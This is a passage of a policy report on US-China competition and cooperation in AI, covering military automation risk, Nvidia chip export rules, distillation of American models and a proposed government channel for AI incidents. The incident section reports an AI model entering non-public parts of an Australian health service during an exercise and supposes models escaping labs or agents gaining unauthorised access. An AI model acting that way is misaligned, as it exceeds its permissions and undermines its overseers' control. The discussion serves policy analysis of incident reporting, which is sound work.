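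Stock markets have suffered a similar chain reaction. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent, most of it within minutes, before they recovered. After the crash, exchanges added to their rules for halting trading when prices fall too fast, but no one has the authority to halt two hostile militaries.

### Could military AI prevent a war?

Supporters of military AI reply that human error also causes wars. Better sensors could have shown the Patriot crew that the Tornado was a friendly aircraft. If software can reliably distinguish a warship from a ferry, fewer civilians will die and the other side will have fewer reasons to retaliate. Better intelligence can also show that a feared attack is not coming, which is what Milley wanted to tell Li in 2020.

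Drones may make crises easier to control too, because no one dies when they crash. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The 2001 collision would have been much easier to settle if Wang Wei had not died and China had not held 24 Americans. But governments may send drones on riskier missions, and shoot them down more readily, because little seems to be at stake.

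The argument from precision is strongest for defensive weapons and for identifying civilians, and weaker for weapons that threaten a nuclear deterrent. Drones that could find and destroy China's mobile missile launchers would give Beijing a reason to fire early, even if the drones never made a mistake. Nobody has enough evidence to say whether AI will prevent more accidents than it causes. The answer probably depends on testing, which neither military believes it has enough time for.

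### Measures the two militaries could take

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several confidence-building measures on military AI for states in general in 2021, and CNAS recommends negotiating such measures with China. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has responded in detail to most of these ideas, so the objections below are inferences from positions each has taken on similar questions.

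| Measure | Likely Chinese objection | Likely American objection |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft | They would make American patrols near China safer and so encourage more of them | They could restrict the drones meant to delay an invasion of Taiwan |
| Lights or radio signals showing that a craft is operating autonomously | They would reveal which systems work without an operator | An enemy could fake the signals or use them to find targets |
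| Areas closed to armed autonomous craft | China would not accept limits on its forces around Taiwan | The closure would help the side with more forces nearby, which is China |
| Advance notice of large swarm exercises | It would expose new capabilities to a stronger rival | China could stop giving notice in a crisis, when it matters most |
| Talks on how to test military AI | American questions could reveal weaknesses in Chinese systems | Better testing would make Chinese weapons more effective |

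Rules for encounters with uncrewed craft are probably the easiest place to start. The existing rules assume a captain or pilot who can answer the radio. The two militaries could agree on a fixed distance that uncrewed craft must keep from other vessels, and on whom to call when one comes too close. The US-Soviet agreement of 1972 suggests that such rules last when both sides need protection. China will have more to gain from these rules as it sends more of its own drones far from its coast.

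A call to explain a malfunction would help only if the other side believed the explanation. In Payne's games, when an accident made a player's action more violent, only that player knew it was an accident, and its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. A government could support its explanation by handing over the drone's electronic records, much as Washington in 2001 released video of an earlier close pass by Wang Wei. But those records might also reveal how the drone chooses its targets.

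## Export controls on AI chips

Drones, early-warning software and frontier models all run on chips, and American companies design the best chips for AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, mainly to avoid strengthening the Chinese military. American companies lose sales because of the restrictions, so security and prosperity conflict more directly here than over warheads or hotlines. As a result, Washington has tightened and loosened the rules several times.

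### Why Washington controls chips

A company needs data, algorithms and computing power to train a frontier model. Developers can send data and algorithms across borders electronically, but computing power is much harder to move in secret because training requires tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small town uses. Customs officers can also count and seize chips.

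Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones, using machines from ASML, a Dutch company with no competitor at the most advanced level. US law also covers many foreign products made with American technology, so the US government can forbid a Taiwanese factory from making a chip for a Chinese company.

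The US Commerce Department rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The first major rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence to sell China a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more if it could also exchange data quickly with other chips. The rule also covered supercomputers and chip-making equipment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as powerful as the H100 but had slower connections to other chips, and legally sold it to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the basis of the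 model that made it famous in January 2025.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule replaced the test of connection speed with a test of processing power relative to a chip's size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it also extended licensing to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through other places. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but a lot of fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them.

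| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Barred in October 2022, under licence since January 2026 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023, under licence since January 2026 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, then under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800, with more memory than the H100 | Under licence since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Barred |

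In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for large chip purchases in most of the world. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes an Nvidia executive as saying the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to comply. It also began trying to limit sales of Chinese chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that officials warned companies that using certain Huawei AI chips could break American law.

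### Selling the second-best chip

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice banned its sale there. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had failed and were giving the Chinese market to Huawei. In July the administration reversed the ban, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

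Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the sales by saying that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips are harder for Huawei to win over, and Washington can still threaten to cut off their supply. Critics replied that a chip that is too dangerous to sell does not become safer when the government takes a share of the price. Lutnick also said that the H20 decision was part of a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. That makes it harder to present the controls as a security measure that Washington would never trade away.

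In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, and officials later discouraged Chinese firms from buying them. Many of those firms wanted Nvidia's chips because they were better than domestic ones, but the government wanted to guarantee customers for Chinese chip makers. China therefore had its own conflict between short-term prosperity and long-term security.

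In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January and applied the same terms to some other chips, including the H100. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence, but now they judge each application on its merits. The rule limits shipments of a product to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers must also check who uses the chips remotely.

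China has bought few of the chips. On 20 November 2026, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said that China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind, The Straits Times reported. He had a reason to stress the small orders, because they make his government's policy look less risky. He also told CNBC that he expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint.

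### China's minerals and the trade truce

China cannot match American chips, but it dominates the production of several materials that American factories need. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's newly made low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. Gallium goes into semiconductors and military radars.

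Beijing first used this power directly against US chip controls in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had tightened the controls again, and China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths to any country. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for several days.

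In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. In October China expanded its rare-earth controls to cover some foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese material, adopting the American method of claiming authority over products made abroad. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, but he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, along with its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026.

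The truce has held, but only through short extensions. The tariff relief and the pause on China's additional rare-earth controls now run to 10 January 2027. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on selling these metals to the American military stayed in force throughout. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed that Beijing had suspended some restrictions without dismantling its system of export controls. The day after China's announcement, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity.

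Each country can therefore hurt the other's industry quickly, and each needs years to replace what the other supplies. This gives both a reason to limit their dispute, but that restraint has mostly protected trade. No published term of the truce requires either government to do anything about AI safety.

### The 2026 rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot import the most advanced chips can still use chips located in Malaysia over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. The 2023 rule forbade exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not make clear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. The Commerce Department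 now claims that the rule always covered such rentals, which surprised companies that thought they were obeying the law.

On 16 November 2026 the department released a rule on this kind of remote access. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That limit equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train V3. On 750 H100s, the same training would take about five months, leaving aside the H100s' faster connections. A Chinese firm renting just under the limit could therefore still train a model as good as V3, but training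 a 2026 frontier model would take far too long.

The rule is stricter than the threshold alone suggests. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined computing power that a data centre's Chinese customers receive, and that linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provide a significant amount must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Chips installed before the rule can fall under it if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Software that only recommends products or content is exempt, so a Chinese shopping site can still rent chips to rank its goods.

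The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Countries that hoped to earn money from both American and Chinese technology companies may now have to choose between them.

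The rule may not survive in court, because the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was a service and so outside its control. The department had also supported a bill to give it that authority, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Commerce Department, a sign of disagreement within the administration. The case for tighter enforcement grew stronger after a scandal over alleged links between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm. Megaspeed is accused of diverting chips to China, which it denies. The scandal led Washington to blacklist the firm, as CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reported.

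China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures. A week later, China still extended the pause on its minerals ban. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing sees the divisions in Washington and wants to keep Trump on its side.

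Under an odd combination of American rules, Nvidia may now be able to sell hundreds of thousands of H200s to buyers inside China, but a Malaysian company needs permission to rent more than about 750 to a Chinese firm. Sales earn money for the US government, and officials know who the buyer is. Renting, however, helps Washington keep some control over how China uses the chips, because they stay outside China and their owner can cut off a customer who breaks the rules.

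### What the capability gap shows

The most ambitious safety argument for the controls is that they lengthen the American lead, and developers could use part of that lead to make their systems safer. This works only if the controls slow China down and American developers use the extra time for safety.

Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines scores from many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match each American advance.

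The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, so the real American lead may be longer. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests, which would make some Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are. The capability gap also depends on the pace of progress. If AI progress doubles in speed, a rival that is still seven months behind will be twice as far behind in capability.

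The gap also does not show how much the controls contributed to it. Epoch's average begins after the October 2022 rule, so it includes no period without controls for comparison. Chinese companies had bought H800s legally, stockpiled other chips and rented more abroad. The United States also has more private investment in AI, and would probably have led even without controls.

Testimony from Chinese developers is better evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He complained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power and left little for research.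 Both men had reasons to play down expectations, but their complaints are plausible. A shortage of chips may limit how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model.

Evidence that the United States uses its lead for safety is harder to find. In his AI strategy for the Pentagon, Hegseth treated delay as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. American companies also compete with each other, so a company seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. A company in that position would lose customers at home if it slowed down for safety, however far behind China was.

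The controls may also make China more hostile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when both teams know their positions, safety equals the lead divided by enmity, so controls increase safety only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. For example, if controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. Nobody can measure either effect precisely enough to say which is larger.

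### Military uses and smuggled chips

The stated purpose of the 2022 rule was to slow Chinese military modernisation. The controls are more likely to limit military work that requires huge amounts of computing power than to keep AI out of Chinese weapons altogether. The Chinese military needs large numbers of chips to simulate weapons, sort intelligence and train its own models, but a drone needs only a small chip to recognise a ship, and an army can run an open-weight model on a modest number of older chips. Civilian products can also reach the armed forces. Norinco, for example, has a military vehicle that uses a DeepSeek model.

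Smuggling further weakens the controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A military laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can probably get them. Smuggling enough for the largest data centres is harder, because they need large numbers of matching chips, spare parts and help from the manufacturer.

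Chips could also help governments verify compliance with an agreement on AI, because inspectors can count them and some could transmit their location or how much computing they do. Export controls support such schemes only if both governments trust the suppliers of the chips that matter. China's questions about hidden functions in the H20 suggest that it would be very suspicious of an American chip that transmits such data.

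### Would China build its own chips anyway?

Huang and many Chinese commentators argue that the controls speed up the development they are meant to prevent. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, quotes Chinese experts who predict that tighter restrictions will not stop China and could lead to more innovation at home. If China stops needing American chips, Washington will lose its leverage and much of its ability to see how large China's AI projects are.

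China's output of AI chips is growing from a low base. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. By its specifications, a 910C has roughly three-quarters of the processing power of Nvidia's H100. But Nvidia sells millions of chips a year that are more powerful than the 910C, and an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be only a few per cent of Nvidia's. Chinese factories also struggle to get the fast memory that AI chips need, partly because the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024.

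China began spending heavily on its chip industry in 2014, long before the AI chip controls, so the controls did not create its goal of self-reliance. The small H200 orders also suggest that selling China more American chips would not make it abandon that goal. However, the United States banned the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, which gives Chinese companies good reason to prefer a weaker chip whose supply no foreign government can cut off. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory probably slow China more reliably than controls on finished chips, because they restrict Chinese chip factories as well as the companies that buy from them.

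### Copying American models

Chinese developers can make up for some of the missing computing power through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and official documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry, with the government's encouragement (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

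The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) also describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that shows how this works. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An American company had paid once for the computing power to produce each good answer, which the Chinese team could then use repeatedly.

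Companies everywhere use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models. American officials accept that it can be legitimate, but they object to collecting outputs secretly and on a huge scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours strict chip controls, so the accusation also served its interests. In July Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Bessent threatened sanctions that month. The sanctions Washington imposed on five Chinese firms in October concerned the alleged theft of Google's trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing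 blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), so they were not a response to distillation.

Chip controls make distillation more attractive, but developers would have used it anyway because it saves money. Distillation cannot copy everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. It may therefore help China stay close behind the United States but not overtake it, making it harder for the United States to build the long lead the controls are supposed to provide.

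A developer can also copy a model's skill in programming or biology without copying its training to refuse dangerous requests, and may then release the copy with open weights. American companies have responded partly by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which also makes the models harder for independent safety researchers to study.

### Taiwan's factories

Chip controls could also affect the risk of war over Taiwan. TSMC's factories there are too delicate to survive a serious battle, and the American and Chinese economies would both suffer if the factories stopped working. Some writers call this deterrent Taiwan's "silicon shield". But if China can no longer buy TSMC's best chips, it has less to lose if the factories are destroyed. Chinese leaders who believed that AI would decide the balance of power might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to deny the chips to the United States.

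This argument identifies a possible incentive but is not evidence of a Chinese plan. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before the island made microchips, and would weigh sanctions, military losses and the danger of nuclear war before attacking. China also still depends on TSMC for many less advanced chips. The United States has reduced its dependence slightly by getting TSMC to build factories in Arizona, but most of the supply of advanced AI chips will come from Taiwan for years. Washington's stake in defending Taiwan therefore increases as American AI companies grow, while the controls reduce China's interest in keeping the factories running.

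### Should chips be part of the safety talks?

Chinese officials often say that the controls destroy the trust needed for cooperation. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, the commerce ministry lists American measures since the Busan meeting, including the remote-access rule and more than 20 steps by the US telecommunications regulator. Tong Zhao suggests that China may have rejected the 2024 Seoul text partly in protest at chip controls, which gives the complaint some support. But Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety when he spoke in Shenzhen, days after the 2026 rule came out, so the controls do not make cooperation impossible, at least while the two leaders want good relations.

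People who want to keep chips out of AI safety talks fear that China would demand chips in return for steps that also protect China. A warning about an AI system that has escaped its developers' control is useful to both countries, and neither should have to make concessions to get one. Linking chips to safety talks would also let a dispute over export licences cut off communication about safety. And China could stop keeping a safety promise at any time, when the United States could no longer take back the chips it had delivered.

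Those who want to include chips in negotiations reply that China has little reason to accept limits on its AI while the United States tries to keep it behind. Chinese officials may see safety proposals as another attempt to hold China back. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert quoted by Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting, argued that economic ties should advance alongside strategic stability, and that the two governments had to manage their differences over the new rule. Access to chips is also one of the few things Washington can offer that Beijing cannot easily get elsewhere, although China's small H200 orders suggest that the offer is worth less than it was.

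The better answer probably depends on what the talks are about. The two governments can warn each other about accidents, or compare ways of testing models, without mentioning export licences. But limits on the largest training runs would have to apply to computing power, so the governments could not agree on them without discussing it. In that case Washington could offer access to rented chips outside China, and renew the licences each year only if both governments kept to the agreement. It would then not have to hand over hardware that it could never recover.

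Congress may make such a bargain harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling that they would push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump can change a Commerce Department rule fairly easily, as he did with the H20, but he could not trade away a control that Congress had written into law.

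## Government talks on AI and the incident channel

Chip controls limit the hardware China can buy, but they do nothing when an AI system in one country attacks a computer in the other. Such an attack may happen without either government ordering it or knowing where it came from. Officials from the two countries have discussed accidents of this kind and the danger that criminals or terrorists will get hold of powerful models. The talks began in 2024, lapsed, and resumed in 2026.

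### One meeting in Geneva

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

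MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the delegations were mismatched. The United States had sent technical experts and China had sent political officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. In Geopolitechs' more charitable reading, China seems to have treated the AI talks much as it had treated climate talks, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. Diplomats were a sensible choice for the second purpose.

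The two governments issued separate summaries and no joint statement. Washington raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing objected to American chip controls. China also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in making the rules, but the United States did not endorse that and avoided words like "rules" and "standards".

In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office before it took place. Lack of time probably mattered more than the mismatch, which is a weak explanation because either side could have changed its delegation. Trump won the election that November, and his administration showed little interest in AI safety talks for more than a year. During that period, according to Geopolitechs, AI negotiations between the two countries were mostly about chips.

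### The talks restart among the trade negotiators

American priorities changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China had to worry about an American hacking tool that it could not study or use to find weaknesses in its own systems.

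Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

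The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent called the talks on trade and AI very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them constructive. Neither government gave many details.

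The US Treasury had a reason to be involved in AI safety. After Mythos appeared, it worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired their software, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent and He also meet often and report to their leaders, unlike the Geneva delegations. The disadvantage is that if the trade truce collapses when it expires in January 2027, the AI dialogue could stop along with the consultations that host it, even if neither government has decided to give up on AI safety.

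### Two accounts of one agreement

At the Washington summit later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares what each government has published. Some details of the American plans come from a speech Bessent gave in November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
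|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders chose as the term | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | A direct way to alert the other government swiftly to a serious incident | A channel for communication about AI-related incidents |
| Topics for the next round | Testing before release, human authority over important decisions, incident alerts | No detailed list |

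*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) repeats the American claim that Trump and Xi agreed on the new term "super intelligence", but Beijing kept "AI" in its own text. The difference matters only when a government has to decide whether an incident falls under the agreement. A fault in a simple program that controls a power station would count under a broad definition of AI, but not under a literal reading of "super intelligence".

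Bessent gave the fullest American description of the talks in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that both countries should have no illusions about their differences. Two days later, a China Daily editorial accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

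The US and Chinese leaders spoke in favour of human control over AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit there that "we have to be careful" with superintelligence, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date, and that officials had been meeting in person and online to discuss the agenda and participants. The article is the only source for the date and was published before it, so it doesn't show that the round took place. Any result is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, where they could announce one.

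### What each side wants from the talks

Both governments want to keep advanced hacking tools and the means of making biological weapons away from criminals and terrorists. A gang that used AI to shut down banks could hurt either country, and neither would gain an advantage from it. Bessent stressed this shared interest in May, and acting on it does not require much trust between the two governments.

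Open-weight models make US-China cooperation on AI risk harder. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that nobody yet knows how to stop users from removing these models' safeguards, and that almost all of China's models are open-weight. If the United States asked China to stop releasing them, Beijing would see an attempt to hold back its industry. It could also point out that the Trump administration encourages American companies to release open models. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that experts from both countries work on making open models safer, rather than on whether to release them.

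The United States also wants to keep its lead. In May Bessent said he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules, then "roll those out to the world". In June he said America's greatest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using.

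If Bessent is right that the talks depend on an American lead, they could end just when both countries have equally dangerous systems. His remarks also reinforce the Chinese suspicion that safety rules are meant to hold China back. He may have been speaking mainly to Americans who think talking to China shows weakness, in which case the remarks are a poor guide to how he negotiates.

China gains status from a dialogue between two "major AI powers", as its foreign ministry calls them. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) and Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported warm official statements about the dialogue in the days after the Washington summit.

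China wants global AI rules as well as a bilateral arrangement. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for rules based on broad consensus, with a central role for the UN and a larger voice for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Xinhua reported that on 23 October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that the United States and China should go beyond preventing risks and discuss global rules and standards.

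China has selfish reasons for this position. It has many supporters in the UN, where a small group of American allies could not write the rules alone. A body to spread AI to poorer countries would also help Chinese companies find customers. The proposal still has some merit, because countries without AI companies would also suffer in a global disaster, and they take no part in talks between Bessent and He.

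In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. That position need not delay an incident channel, because the United States and China can agree on whom to call without agreeing on who should set global rules.

### What a working channel needs

Governments can only report accidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents.

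The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Bessent said in May that everything the leading companies had done with the government was voluntary. A California law passed in 2025 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but the reports go to a state office with no direct line to Beijing. China has stricter rules for computer networks. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious security incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. But those rules are mainly for victims of attacks, and a company whose model behaves strangely in a private test may not consider itself a victim.

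The two governments also have to agree on which incidents warrant an alert. Triolo suggests a low threshold, under which one government would notify the other if an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, expects both governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

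| Incident | Triolo's threshold | Chan's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Alert | Alert |
| An American agent enters a Chinese company's server and does no damage | Alert | No alert |
| An American agent enters a government website in Australia | No alert | No alert, unless it does serious harm |
| A model tries to escape from a laboratory and fails | No alert | No alert |

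The third case happened in June 2026. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, though the company found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. Reports of the fourth case, a failed escape, may be the most useful, because they could warn every developer about a weakness before anyone is hurt. But companies would be least willing to report this case to a foreign government. If the reporting threshold is low, officials who receive a trivial alert every week may stop reading alerts carefully.

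Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sorts incidents by cause, separating accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

The channel also needs technical staff. Triolo thinks they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models. China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it is a network of research institutes with no power over companies. Specialists would understand an alert faster than diplomats, but someone with political authority has to be able to answer it at night or on a public holiday.

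An alert can reveal secrets. If American officials say that a model got past a certain kind of defence, China learns something about what the model can do and which defences are weak. Chan expects cooperation to start with small amounts of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but only if both governments can rely on it to protect sensitive information.

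Finally, both sides need to know what happens after an alert. According to an EconoTimes summary of his argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The receiving government might, for example, agree to acknowledge an alert within an hour and not to treat it as an admission of fault.

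Public statements before the Shenzhen meeting did not say who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what either government should do after an alert. An earlier channel suggests that such gaps matter. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to set up a hotline for disputes about those requests. The ministers responsible met regularly for about two years, and then the arrangement faded as relations worsened. Another reason for concern is China's habit of ignoring military hotlines in a crisis.

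### Nine days in July

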